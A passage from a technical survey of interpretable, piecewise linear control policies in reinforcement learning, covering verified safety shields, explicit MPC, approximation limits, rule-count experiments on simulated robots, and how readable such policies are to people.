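| Car racing | 4,956 | 22 | 4,361 s | 15,892 s |
| Pendulum | 92 | 9,906 | 1,292 s | 113 s |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 1,097 s | 56 s |

On eight tasks, building shields took 87% of the training time on average, even though REVEL built only five new ones per run. The exceptions were the pendulum and cruise control tasks, which have simple safety rules, at 8% and 5%. Verifying the network at each round would have been slower with the tools available in 2020. The verifiers that Anderson and colleagues tried could not verify any network from these tasks within half an hour.

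In the experiments, the proofs cover a fixed number of steps rather than unlimited time, so they guarantee less than a true invariant would. For example, if a lean above 2 counts as unsafe, the three-region policy keeps a pole that starts at 1.85 safe for three steps, but a steady disturbance can take it past 2 on the fourth. A check that covers only three steps would therefore let the network steer to 1.85. This limit doesn't matter if the proof covers at least a whole episode.

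Anderson and colleagues also had to write the worst-case models by hand. Each task has a piecewise linear model, with straight lines above and below any curved function. For example, sin θ lies between 0.95θ and θ for angles between 0 and 0.5 radians. If the bounds are right, the proof also holds for the curved equations, but wide bounds make the shield more cautious.

### What the arrangement gives up

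A readable backup program does not explain the network. In Zhu and colleagues' pendulum test, the program supplied 65 of the five million actions. Reading it shows which states the system will avoid and what happens in those 65 cases, but almost nothing about why the pendulum moves as it does the rest of the time.

A cautious shield can also reduce performance. In REVEL's cruise-control task, the car with the fixed shield was the first to slow down, while the car with updated shields closed the gap faster and still didn't crash. A single correction also may not be enough. In the eight-car platoon, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so the shield had to act several times in a row before the cars reached states that the network could handle.

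The run-time check depends on the same model as the proof, so if the model is wrong, the shield can approve an action that causes a failure. If the pole's true growth factor is again 1.6 instead of the model's 1.5, this can happen at a lean of 1.5, where the network outputs a push of −0.6. The check predicts a next lean of at most 1.75 and approves the push, but the true next lean is 1.8 even with no disturbance. The shield then takes over too late. Even with its strongest push, the lean grows to 1.88 and then 2.01, and the pole falls.

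### Shields that learn the model

Nobody can write a worst-case model by hand when the dynamics are unknown, so *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents SPICE, a system that learns the model from data. SPICE stores no backup policy. Near the current state, it approximates the learned model by a linear formula with an error margin. It then works backwards from the safety rule to find which sequences of actions are safe for the next few steps, and picks the one whose first action is closest to the network's.

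In one of their examples, a car travels at 0.9 and must not exceed 1. Each step adds 0.1 times the acceleration to the speed, with an error of up to 0.01. To be safe for two steps, the accelerations must satisfy

a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

If the network outputs a₀ = 1, the closest safe value is 0.9, provided the car then brakes slightly. The paper gives 0.8, which would be correct if the car couldn't brake.

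Choosing the closest safe action changes the network's output less than switching to a backup does. At a lean of 1.5, if the network outputs −0.5, the pole's shield replaces it with the backup's −1, although −0.55 would be enough. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (2022) describes another shield that makes the smallest possible correction and works directly on a nonlinear model.

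On REVEL's ten benchmarks, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO on average, but still had violations on eight of them, including 1,211 on the pendulum and 1,861 on one obstacle task. The first round of training has no shield because there is no model yet. Later violations come from errors in the model and from looking only a few steps ahead. REVEL's proofs rule out violations on the same tasks, but they rely on hand-built models.

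In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models*, Wang and Zhu reduce both kinds of error. Their system, VELM, searches for a short formula of arithmetic, sines and cosines that fits the recorded motion. A verifier can use such a formula to track the motion over a whole task. The shield has a separate linear rule for each time step rather than for each region. It allows the network's action if every possible next state lies in a set of states that the system could have reached by then under the verified rules.

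VELM had 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE and usually intervened less often. On cart-pole, for example, it intervened in 12% of steps, compared with 81% for SPICE. Building the shield took about 28% of VELM's running time. VELM's reward was close to that of an unshielded network on every task except a seven-variable model of a molecular network. In that task, the system starts close to the unsafe states, and the shield made 49% of the decisions.

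The guarantee is now only probabilistic. If the model is wrong with probability below δ at each step, the system is still safe after t steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. With δ = 0.001 and 200 steps, this lower bound is only 82%. The observed safety record was far better, but δ is hard to know. Wang and Zhu set the model's error margin to cover the largest error in their data, which may not include rare events.

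### Other ways to build a shield

Rules that change with time can handle very large systems when the dynamics are known and linear. In *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xiong and Jagannathan (2021) generate ten LQR controllers by randomly varying the cost function and dynamics, rather than by imitating a network. They then search for an order in which to use them, 100 steps each, that keeps every reachable state safe for 500 or 1,000 steps. They verified a system with 896 state variables in 49 minutes on average, though it is less difficult than its size suggests because it consists of 32 copies of a 28-variable helicopter model. On 13 of 20 benchmarks, the tool of Zhu and colleagues found no verified controller within an hour.

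Xiong and Jagannathan also kept the shield on while the network trained. On 19 of the 23 listed benchmarks, the resulting policies earned more reward than networks trained without a shield. On two of the others, they earned only 60% as much.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, replace the polynomial test with a linear one. Their shield for a quadcopter, with angle η and angular velocity ω, compares the network's command c with that of a verified linear rule:

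```
k = -0.48η - 1.29ω
if |c - k| > 0.59:  use k
else:               use c
```

If c counts as an input, this shield is a piecewise linear policy with three regions. The shield doesn't predict the next state. Any deviation below the threshold acts like an extra disturbance, which the verified rule must be able to absorb. For the pole, suppose the rule is u = −x and the threshold is 0.4. From a lean of at most 1, the next lean is at most 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1, so the pole stays between −1 and 1.

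The simpler test is more restrictive here because it blocks strong pushes even when the pole is upright. On their own benchmarks, however, Shi and colleagues report 1.5 times fewer interventions than with Zhu and colleagues' shields, 2.2 times less time overhead and 3.9 times less memory use. They also report that the shields corrected every unsafe command.

*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) lists all the safe actions for each state instead of choosing one backup action. It divides the states into a grid and repeatedly deletes any cell in which every action might lead to an unsafe or deleted cell. Suppose the pole's motor can only push with −1, 0 or 1, leans beyond 2 are unsafe, and the cells are 0.2 wide. The tool first deletes the cell from 1.8 to 2, because even a full push can leave the lean at 2.1, and deletes its mirror image for the same reason. The remaining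 18 cells all have a safe action, and they cover exactly the invariant from −1.8 to 1.8.

Many neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so the tool merges them into an axis-aligned tree. For the pole, the 18 cells become five regions:

| Lean | Safe pushes |
|---|---|
| −1.8 to −1 | 1 |
| −1 to −0.4 | 0, 1 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 0.4 to 1 | −1, 0 |
| 1 to 1.8 | −1 |

The tree is exactly equivalent to the grid, but the grid itself has not been proven safe. Brorholt and colleagues simulate a sample of states from each cell to find out where an action can lead. If none of the simulations for the cell from 1.8 to 2 included a positive disturbance, the tool would wrongly keep that cell. However, sampling is much faster than proof. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports that, for a bouncing ball on the same grid, sampling took 17 minutes and a method that is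 safe by construction took 41 hours. A shield built from too few samples on a coarser grid let the ball fail.

Better verifiers may make shields unnecessary for some tasks. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu et al., 2024) trains several neural controllers for different starting states and verifies the networks themselves. The proofs cover a limited number of steps, but up to about ten times as many as earlier methods could verify.

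## What is given up when the number of regions is small

A shield can be crude because the network chooses most of the actions. A piecewise linear policy that has to choose every action itself may perform worse when the number of regions is limited. For some problems the optimal policy is itself piecewise linear, so no performance is lost, while for others no finite number of regions can reproduce it.

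### Where the best policy is piecewise linear

Explicit MPC is exactly optimal for linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and linear limits. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) gave an algorithm that computes the policy. Looking up an action in the stored policy gives the same result as solving the optimization problem at every step, so the controller keeps all the stability and performance properties of ordinary MPC (*The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*).

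Schaller, Arnström and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers*, derive the result in a few lines. If we guess which limits the best plan reaches exactly, we can treat those limits as equations and ignore the rest. Minimizing a quadratic cost subject to linear equations only requires solving linear equations, so the resulting plan is a linear function of the state. The guess is right if this plan respects the ignored limits and backing away from the other limits would not lower the cost. Both conditions are linear inequalities in the state, so the states where a given guess is right form a region with flat sides.

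For the pole with a plan of one push, the cost 2u² + 4x'² equals 6(u + x)² + 3x². There are two limits, and each is either active or not, so there are four guesses.

| Limits reached | Push | Right when |
|---|---|---|
| neither | u = −x | x is between −1 and 1 |
| upper | u = 1 | x ≤ −1 |
| lower | u = −1 | x ≥ 1 |
| both | impossible | never |

With m limits there are 2ᵐ guesses. A plan of ten pushes has 20 limits and about a million guesses, but for the pole only 21 of them are ever right. The best plan starts with some number of full pushes in one direction and then stays within the limits, so there are ten cases for each direction and one with no full pushes. Solvers avoid trying every guess by moving from each region to its neighbours.

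Other systems have far more regions. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) describes the number as growing exponentially with the state dimension and the number of constraints, which makes explicit MPC intractable for large systems. *On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (2023) gives the same reason for learning an approximate policy from sample runs. Explicit MPC is practical for small problems. Schaller and colleagues generate code that finds the answer in as little as a few hundred nanoseconds on a laptop, but storing K regions can take up to K times as many numbers as storing the original problem.

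Some of this growth comes from dividing time into steps. In *On Linear Critical-Region Boundaries in Continuous-Time Multiparametric Optimal Control*, Lamakani and Pistikopoulos (2026) solved one problem, with three state variables and a five-second plan, in both discrete and continuous time. Dividing the plan into five steps gave 23 regions and dividing it into ten gave 77, while the continuous-time solution had five. In one of those five, the action is within its limits throughout. In two, it is at the upper or lower limit throughout, and in the other two it starts at one of those limits and is then free.

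A continuous-time controller that keeps replanning needs only the start of each plan. Here, that initial action is −(0.208x₁ + 0.861x₂ + 0.265x₃), cut off at −0.4 and 0.4, which gives three rules. The rest of the plan is not piecewise linear, because the time at which the action leaves its limit is a curved function of the starting state.

### Mazes and gridworlds

Some navigation problems also have small optimal policies. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin proved in 2022 that mazes with k obstacles in d dimensions have an optimal policy that is an oblique tree of depth on the order of log k + 2ᵈ. In two or three dimensions, doubling the number of obstacles therefore adds only a constant number of levels.

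*Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon, 2024) studies a square divided into straight-sided regions, each allowing movement only in certain directions. The task is to get from a fixed start to a target region in as few moves as possible. In the paper's simplest example, five regions force the agent to spiral around the target, and one action per region is enough.

A policy sometimes needs more regions than the environment has to follow the shortest path. In one example, the path crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left. Because the path never crosses itself, a straight cut can separate the two crossings, and the policy can use a different region for each. But a long path may cross a region many times and need many cuts.

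Shabadi and colleagues avoid these cuts by using loops. Their programs are made of blocks of the form "do these moves until you reach that edge". The program for the spiral has one such block with four instructions, which the agent repeats until it arrives. They prove that an optimal program never needs more than order R⁴ instructions for R regions. It has one block for each of at most R² edges, and the mth block has at most 12m instructions. For five regions these limits add up to 3,900 instructions, so the bound is very loose for the spiral.

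The bound also treats every coordinate in the program as one unit of memory. The number of digits in a coordinate can grow with the length of the path, so a program with few instructions may still take a lot of space.

### Curved functions

Most control problems have nonlinear dynamics, and their best policies are usually curved. For example, the torque that holds a pendulum still is proportional to the sine of its angle. Suppose we approximate sin x between 0 and π by straight pieces of equal width h that meet the curve at their ends. The error is at most h²/8, because the second derivative of sin x never exceeds 1 in size. Keeping the error within 0.01 requires h to be at most 0.283, so we need at least 12 pieces. With constant pieces, the error falls only in proportion to h.

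| Largest error | Linear pieces | Constant pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 12 | 158 |
| 0.001 | 36 | 1,571 |

These counts depend on how we fit the pieces. Raising all the linear pieces by half the error, so that they lie partly above the curve, reduces the count from 12 to eight.

The growth with the number of variables is a bigger problem. With 12 intervals for each of four variables, a grid has 12⁴ = 20,736 boxes. If the action is the sum of four sines, the errors can still add up to nearly 0.04. Keeping the total within 0.01 takes 23 intervals per variable, or about 280,000 boxes. Each further tenfold improvement in accuracy multiplies the number of boxes by about 100.

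*Approximate explicit model predictive control via piecewise nonlinear system identification* (2016) reports that piecewise linear approximations of MPC policies normally need an excessive number of regions, so it uses nonlinear rules in fewer regions.

A program for the sum of four sines can be short if the language allows addition. It could consist of four lists of 12 linear pieces and one sum. A ReLU network with a single layer of 48 hidden units would also be enough. The grammar of Orfanos and Lelis can't add the results of two if-statements, so a program written in it has to list every combination of pieces separately.

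Depth lets a network reuse pieces in another way. Applying the folding function described earlier k times gives a sawtooth with 2ᵏ pieces. Telgarsky used functions of this kind in 2016 to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. They can also approximate ordinary curves. If gₖ is the result of k folds, then

x² ≈ x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − … − gₖ(x)/4ᵏ

with an error of at most 1/4ᵏ⁺¹. With ten folds, the error is below 0.0000003 if the output can read every layer. A flat list of the same rules would need 1,024 lines. A program with a loop would be short too, but a solver might still have to deal with all 1,024 cases.

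### Errors in the action and losses in reward

Counting the regions needed to keep the action's error small can overstate how many good control requires. In the pole example, a push that differs from the best one by e raises the cost by 6e², as long as the best push is within the motor's limits. An error of 0.1 therefore raises the cost by 0.06, and an error of 0.01 raises it by 0.0006. A smooth cost is almost flat near the best action, so a fairly coarse policy can perform almost as well as the exact one.

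A large error in the action can also have little effect on the objective. Bae, Kim and Kim (2023), in *Universal Approximation of Parametric Optimization via Neural Networks*, give an example in which the best action jumps. The aim is to maximize θx₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ must be at least zero and add up to at most 1. The best choice is (0, 1) if θ is below 1 and (1, 0) if θ is above 1. No continuous policy can follow this jump.

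Bae and colleagues approximate such policies by computing the best action at sample points and interpolating between them. With samples at θ = 0.9 and θ = 1.1, the interpolated action at θ = 0.95 is (0.25, 0.75). Each component is off by 0.25, but the value is only slightly lower, at 0.9875 instead of 1. An if-then-else program needs only two regions to solve this problem exactly, because its action can jump at the boundary between them.

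Small errors can also cause failure. If the pole is near 1.8 and the disturbance is against it, any push weaker than the maximum lets it fall. A policy may therefore need fine detail in a few places and very little elsewhere, which suits a tree better than an even grid.

### Curved borders

Sometimes the rules are simple and only the border between them is curved. A standard example is a cart with position p and velocity v that must come to rest at p = 0 as quickly as possible, with an acceleration between −1 and 1. The best policy accelerates fully in one direction and then brakes fully. A cart at speed |v| needs a distance of v²/2 to stop, so the border between the two actions is the curve p = −v|v|/2.

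An oblique tree can only approximate this curve with straight lines. Suppose it uses a single line, p = −v/2, and the cart starts at rest.

- From p = 1, the cart reaches the line at p = 0.5 with v = −1, which is exactly the right moment to brake. It stops at the target after 2 seconds, the shortest possible time.
- From p = 4, it starts to brake 1.19 units from the target but needs 2.81 units to stop, so it overshoots by 1.63.
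- From p = 0.25, it brakes too early. Both actions then push it back to the line, so the motor chatters while the cart creeps towards the target. It takes 2.5 seconds to cover 99% of the distance, while the best policy covers all of it in 1 second.

More lines reduce both kinds of error. For speeds up to 2, four lines on each side stay within about 0.03 of the curve. With more state variables, the border becomes a curved surface, and the number of flat pieces grows as it does for curved functions.

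A designer could instead supply v|v| as an extra input. A single test, p + 0.5v|v| > 0, then gives the exact border. The policy is as short as before, but it is no longer piecewise linear in p and v, so linear programming can't check it without an approximation.

Lamakani and Pistikopoulos worked out when the borders between regions are flat for continuous-time linear systems with a quadratic cost. A region ends where the best plan begins to touch a limit or leave it. The border is flat if this happens at the start or end of the plan whatever the starting state, and generally curved if the moment changes with the starting state. All the borders are flat when each plan switches between limited and free action at most once, as in their example with five regions.

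### Memory, loops and images

Some tasks are impossible for any policy that uses only the present state, however many regions it has. Suppose a steady disturbance of either 0.1 or −0.1 acts on the pole, and the controller measures only the lean. To hold the pole exactly upright, the controller must output −0.1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. But the lean is zero in both cases, so no fixed function of the lean, including a neural network without memory, can output both values.

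As with the PID programs, adding one state variable solves the problem. Let s be the running total of all past leans. The middle rule becomes u = −x − 0.1s. Near upright, the pole then settles at a lean of exactly zero, with s at 1 or −1, depending on the disturbance. The policy is still piecewise linear, but in two variables.

This works when the designer knows what to store and the memory has a fixed size, unlike the growing queue in breadth-first search. Shabadi and colleagues' programs only have to store which block is running.

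Images cause a different difficulty. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 variables, and a single pixel gives the controller almost no information. If the image shows one white dot on a black background, a linear rule can find the dot's column by weighting each pixel by its column number. If there are two dots, the same rule returns the sum of their column numbers. Finding each object requires many more cases.

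Policies based on distances to stored states have a similar problem. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (Akrour, Tateo and Peters, 2020) describes a policy that chooses actions by comparing the current state with a few states seen during training. The policy uses ordinary distance, and the paper leaves images to future work because they would require learning a better measure. When images are compared pixel by pixel, moving a white dot one column changes the image as much as moving it 50.

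For these reasons, most experiments with small piecewise linear policies take a few meaningful variables as input, such as the joint angles and speeds in the robot experiments below. A separate network could extract such variables from images, but the short program would then describe only part of the controller.

### Eight rules and a large selector

The theory does not determine how much performance a policy loses on a typical robot task when it has few rules. Wabartha and Pineau measured this with the HyperCombinator, their policy in which a neural network selects one linear rule at each step. They trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, replacing only the policy network and keeping the network that estimates the Q-function.

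The selector scores each rule, and the highest-scoring rule sets the action. The gradients come from a soft version of this choice, as in the control trees of Paleja and colleagues. During training, the selector can collapse to picking the same rule everywhere, so Wabartha and Pineau add a bonus for using all the rules about equally often.

They compared versions with 8 and 64 rules to an ordinary SAC policy on 23 simulated control tasks, with ten training runs each. The scores below are averages over the middle half of the results, and the maximum score is 1.

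| Policy | Score | 95% interval | Tasks at most 3% worse than SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 rules | 0.81 | 0.78–0.83 | 57% |
| 64 rules | 0.85 | 0.83–0.87 | 78% |
| SAC | 0.87 | 0.86–0.88 | – |

The average loss is small even with eight rules, but on 10 of the 23 tasks the loss is more than 3%. These scores come from the first million training steps. When Wabartha and Pineau trained on four tasks for five million steps, the neural policy eventually matched or overtook the HyperCombinator. On two of the three humanoid tasks, both HyperCombinator versions were ahead between about one and three million steps. Having few rules therefore seems to speed up early learning on some tasks but reduce performance more later.

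On a walking task, Wabartha and Pineau varied the number of rules from 4 to 256. With four rules, the policy earned an average reward of more than 900 out of a possible 1,000. The reward rose with more rules, came close to SAC's at 128, and fell at 256, possibly because learning to combine so many rules is harder for the selector.

Shrinking the neural policy worked much less well than using the HyperCombinator. On the "Cheetah run" task, ordinary SAC networks needed at least 200 different rules per episode to reach a reward of 700, and those that used fewer than 100 barely passed 600. The HyperCombinator with eight rules did better than even the largest SAC network. However, Wabartha and Pineau had tuned the selector's settings on this task and left SAC at its defaults.

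In a harder test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk to a goal through mazes of four shapes, with little feedback along the way. The baseline was a neural policy trained with RIS, an algorithm that uses intermediate goals. With 64 rules, the HyperCombinator did well in all four mazes. With 8 or 16, it usually solved the U-shaped maze, and with 16 it usually solved the S-shaped one too. In the other two, the small versions reached the goal in at least one training run. All versions needed more training than the neural policy and failed more often.

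The small number of rules may not be the only reason the HyperCombinator does worse. Because memory was limited, it trained on batches of 1,024 samples, while the neural policy trained on batches of 2,048. Wabartha and Pineau confirmed that the neural policy also does worse with the smaller batch. Every version reached the goal at least once in each maze, so eight rules can express a successful policy even where training usually fails to find one.

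In all these experiments, the number of rules was small, but the selector could still create a very large number of regions. The scores therefore show that eight linear rules are often sufficient when a large network selects where each one applies, but not that eight regions are sufficient.

### Eight rules in at most eight regions

*SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) replaces the large selector with a linear one. Each of its eight linear rules has a score that is also a weighted sum of the state variables, and the rule with the highest score applies. Comparing two scores gives one linear inequality, so each rule covers a single convex region with at most seven flat borders, and there are at most eight regions.

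SMoSE was trained with SAC on six simulated robots, with ten runs of a million steps each, and every policy was tested on 100 episodes. Three ordinary networks were trained the same way. The small network has about as many weights as SMoSE uses for one decision, the medium one has about as many as SMoSE has in total, and the large one has around 70,000, the usual size for SAC.

| Task | SMoSE | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
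|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,224 | 2,967 | 4,021 | 4,358 |
| Hopper | 2,816 | 3,076 | 3,224 | 2,636 |
| Ant | 3,245 | 4,163 | 4,894 | 5,255 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,310 | 7,214 | 8,992 | 11,810 |
| Reacher | −5.5 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.8 |
| Swimmer | 45 | 59 | 72 | 69 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, policies with eight regions earn the same reward as the large network or slightly less. On Ant and HalfCheetah, they earn 38% less. The average for Ant is pulled down by three of the ten training runs, which ended well below the others.

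The policies that Orfanos and Lelis translated from tiny networks show a similar pattern. Policies from networks with six hidden units, and so at most 64 regions, did much worse on HalfCheetah and Ant than those from networks with 32 hidden units, but about equally well on Hopper. The two studies trained their policies differently, so their scores are not directly comparable, but in both, HalfCheetah and Ant benefited most from additional regions.

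Swimmer is the exception. SMoSE scored only 45, but the large network scored only 69, and the six-unit policies of Orfanos and Lelis scored more than five times as high as the large network. SMoSE's low score therefore reflects how SAC learns this task more than it reflects the number of regions.

On HalfCheetah, the small network used for comparison has 372 weights and constants, which is consistent with a single layer of 12 hidden units. A network of that shape can have up to 4,096 regions, yet this one scored slightly lower than SMoSE with eight. Having many regions is of limited use if a few weights determine all their rules, whereas SMoSE's eight rules can each be set freely.

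Vincze and colleagues also report that SMoSE beat earlier interpretable policies on five of the six tasks. This comparison is weaker because they read the earlier scores off published plots. One earlier method, with 40 stored states, has exactly the same average and spread for Ant as for HalfCheetah, which looks like a copying error.

That method comes from Akrour and colleagues, who found that ten stored states were enough for a walking robot with 28 state variables. An earlier, similar method had used over 3,000 for a double pendulum with four state variables. But their policy blends the actions of all the stored states according to how close each is to the current state, because choosing only the nearest one made learning difficult. Ten stored states therefore produce a smooth, curved policy rather than ten regions.

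### Losses that come from training

A low score may mean that no good policy of the chosen size exists, or that one exists but training didn't find it. Wabartha and Pineau's tests of other methods on Cheetah run show how hard it is to tell which. They trained π-PRL, Qiu and Zhu's tree-learning method, with linear rules for 15 million steps, and its average reward stayed below 400. But a neural network trained with the same underlying algorithm also stalled just below 400, so the tree was probably not the main obstacle. When they combined π-PRL with SAC, it improved but still mostly scored lower than the HyperCombinator with eight rules, even though its trees could blend their leaves.

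Imitation did worse still. Wabartha and Pineau trained a network with 32 hidden units to copy a successful policy on a million recorded states. Its error on those states fell steadily, but it never learned to run properly. Adding states the small network had reached, as DAgger does, didn't help. Orfanos and Lelis had trained policies of the same size directly on reward, and these did about as well as Vincze and colleagues' large network on the similar HalfCheetah task.

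As in the corridor example, the simple policy that most closely copies a large one may not be the best simple policy. Akrour and colleagues point out that a simple policy may need a completely different strategy, such as crawling instead of running. The performance gap between a large policy and its small imitation can therefore be much larger than the loss that a small number of regions makes unavoidable.

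## What people can read from a piecewise linear policy

Engineers usually accept some loss of performance because they expect to be able to read the policy. Whether they can read it depends on what they want to know. Suppose the pole leans at 1.2 and the motor pushes with −1.

| Question | Answer for the pole | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why this action now? | The lean is above 1, so the motor pushes as hard as it can | one path and one rule |
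| What would have changed it? | A lean below 1 | the neighbouring regions |
| What does the policy do overall? | It pushes against the lean, up to the motor's limit | every region |
| Where will it fail? | Above 1.8, if a disturbance of 0.1 persists | every region and the dynamics |

Readers can't tell from the program alone where the pole will fall. The number 1.8 does not appear in its three lines, and that number would change with a stronger motor. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a sequence of events or a single action. According to the survey, few of them examine what would have changed an action.

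Most tests of readability measure simulatability, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines as how well someone can predict a model's outputs from its explanation. A short program is its own explanation, so here simulatability means how easily a person can work out by hand what the policy will do.

### What a linear rule shows exactly

In a linear rule, a variable's contribution is its weight times its value. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, fitted such a rule to a neural policy for a simulated lunar lander. The lander has four actions, numbered 0 (do nothing), 1 (left engine), 2 (main engine) and 3 (right engine), and the policy rounds the rule's output to the nearest number. This is one of their worked examples, in which neither leg touches the ground:

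| Variable | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | −0.0252 | −0.155 | 0.00 |
| Height | −0.575 | 0.455 | −0.26 |
| Horizontal velocity | −0.676 | 0.021 | −0.01 |
| Vertical velocity | −2.69 | −0.170 | 0.46 |
| Angle | 1.12 | −0.032 | −0.04 |
| Angular velocity | 4.57 | 0.013 | 0.06 |

With the constant of 1.81, the total is 2.02, so the lander fires its main engine. The speed of its fall contributes the most.

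The rule also shows what would have changed the action. If the lander were falling at 0.36 instead of 0.17, the total would be 2.53, and the lander would fire its right engine. That makes no sense as a response to a faster fall, and a reader can find the fault from the rule alone. The fault arises because the rule treats the action numbers as quantities, with the main engine halfway between left and right. Qian and colleagues call this method ill-posed, and the resulting policy did far worse than the network it imitated.

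A variable with a large weight does not always have a large effect on the action. Angular velocity has the largest weight in the table but contributes little, because its values are small. Measuring it in units a hundred times smaller would cut the weight to 0.046 without changing any action. Contributions, which multiply each weight by the variable's value, don't depend on the units, but they still depend on where each scale has its zero. Comparing two states is safest, because the weight times the change in a variable is the same wherever the zero is.

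Correlated inputs cause a different problem. Suppose two sensors both measure the pole's lean. The rules u = −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ and u = −3x₁ + 2x₂ give the same push as long as the sensors agree, so they can't be distinguished using data from working sensors. But the weight of +2 in the second rule seems to mean that the motor pushes the pole over. If x₁ fails and reads zero at a lean of 0.5, the second rule does push the pole over, with a push of +1, while the first rule still pushes the right way, with −0.25.

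A variable can also matter without appearing in the rule. At a lean of 1.2, the pole's rule is u = −1, so the lean has a weight of zero, but this rule applies only because of the lean.

Policies that choose the action with the highest score need another kind of care. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one for Mountain Car, where p is the car's position and v its velocity:

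```
push left:    0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575
no push:     -0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63
push right:  -0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
```

Only the differences between scores matter, so the large weight on v in the middle line does not mean that the car coasts whenever it moves right. At p = −0.5, near the bottom of the valley, the policy pushes left if v is below −0.009 and right if v is between −0.009 and 0.067. It coasts only above 0.067, close to the car's top speed of 0.07.

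### Conditions that are hard to follow

A policy is easiest to read when every test and every rule uses one variable. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* gives an example from a tree for the lunar lander with continuous thrust. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0, then the main engine's action is 2.1 times the angle plus 0.2, and the side engines' action is 9.8 times the angle minus 0.5.

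These simpler rules performed worse. The trees averaged a reward of 300.5 when the rules could use all eight variables, 258.4 with two variables per rule, and 190.1 with one, just below the 200 that counts as a successful landing. Adding leaves raised the reward less than adding variables did.

Oblique tests are harder to read, even in a short program. *Scheduling That Speaks* prints a program for assigning factory jobs to machines that has only two tests. The program gives priority to the job with the most work remaining if

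1.00 + 0.79·LD − 0.84·AM + 1.20·AO − 0.84·JD − 1.84·ST > 0

AM is the share of machines that are free, and AO is the share of operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure how evenly the machines' load, the jobs' remaining time and the shortest remaining operations are balanced. The threshold for each variable depends on the other four. If those four are all 0.5, the test holds for ST below 0.63. If AM is 1 instead, meaning every machine is free, the limit for ST drops to 0.40. The sign of a weight shows whether increasing that variable makes the test easier or harder to satisfy, but a reader needs all five values to know the outcome.

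Large trees are hard to understand as a whole, even when single decisions are easy to trace. In the 769-node Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues, each test is simple and each decision follows a single path. But the tree has 385 leaves, so listing them all isn't a practical way to describe the policy.

### Six criteria for a readable policy

Wabartha and Pineau list six properties that an interpretable piecewise linear policy should ideally have. They use these properties to judge their HyperCombinator, in which a neural network selects one of a few linear rules. The right-hand column below shows how well the pole program meets the same criteria.

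| Criterion | HyperCombinator | Pole program |
|---|---|---|
| A person can follow how a rule computes the action | yes | yes |
| A person can follow how the policy chooses the rule | no | yes |
| Only one rule acts at a time | yes | yes |
| A person can compare the rule in use with the alternatives | yes | yes |
| Each rule covers many similar states | yes, in practice | yes |
| The policy shows how each variable affects success | no | only together with the dynamics |

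The HyperCombinator's designers consider it interpretable only once the choice of rule is given. Using a small tree to choose the rule fixes this. No policy can meet the last criterion on its own, because success also depends on how the system responds.

Even so, a list of the rules and a record of which one acts at each step can be informative. On the cheetah task, the eight-rule policy used each rule for several steps before switching, in a repeating cycle that matched the robot's stride. The cycle resumed after 100 random actions. In a maze, a four-legged robot alternated between rules 0 and 1 to walk straight and between rules 2 and 3 to turn. One run began with rules 2 and 3, and a video confirmed that the robot had started facing the wrong way.

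A reader can see how the rules differ by comparing their weights. In one part of the cheetah's action, the weights of rules 2 and 3 have the same sign for five variables and opposite signs for another. In the cart-and-pole task, rules 2 and 6 are almost identical, so only about seven of the eight rules are distinct.

These readings depend on details that are easy to get wrong, such as how an angle is measured. Wabartha and Pineau read a positive weight on cos θ as moving the cart right when the pole tilts right. This is correct if θ is measured from the horizontal, but it can't be if θ is measured from the vertical, because the cosine is then the same for left and right tilts. Wabartha and Pineau also interpreted their own policies with the help of videos, which doesn't show that anyone else could interpret them.

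### Tests with people

Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three cart-and-pole policies: a decision tree, an ordered list of rules and a simplified neural network. For each policy, the participants worked out the action in five states and then rated how usable and interpretable the policy was.

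Participants rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with both. The differences were large. For the ratings, F(2, 28) = 19.12 gives a partial eta squared of 0.58, so the type of policy accounts for 58% of the variation left after removing differences between participants. For the times, the test statistic of 26 gives a Kendall's W of 0.87, where 1 would mean that every participant's times put the three policies in the same order.

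However, the study measured ratings and times, not how often people were right. Silva and colleagues also simplified the network so that people could do the arithmetic, removing its activation functions and reducing its weights to two values. Without activation functions, layers of weighted sums are equivalent to a single weighted sum, so participants were in effect comparing if-then tests with linear scores. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up.

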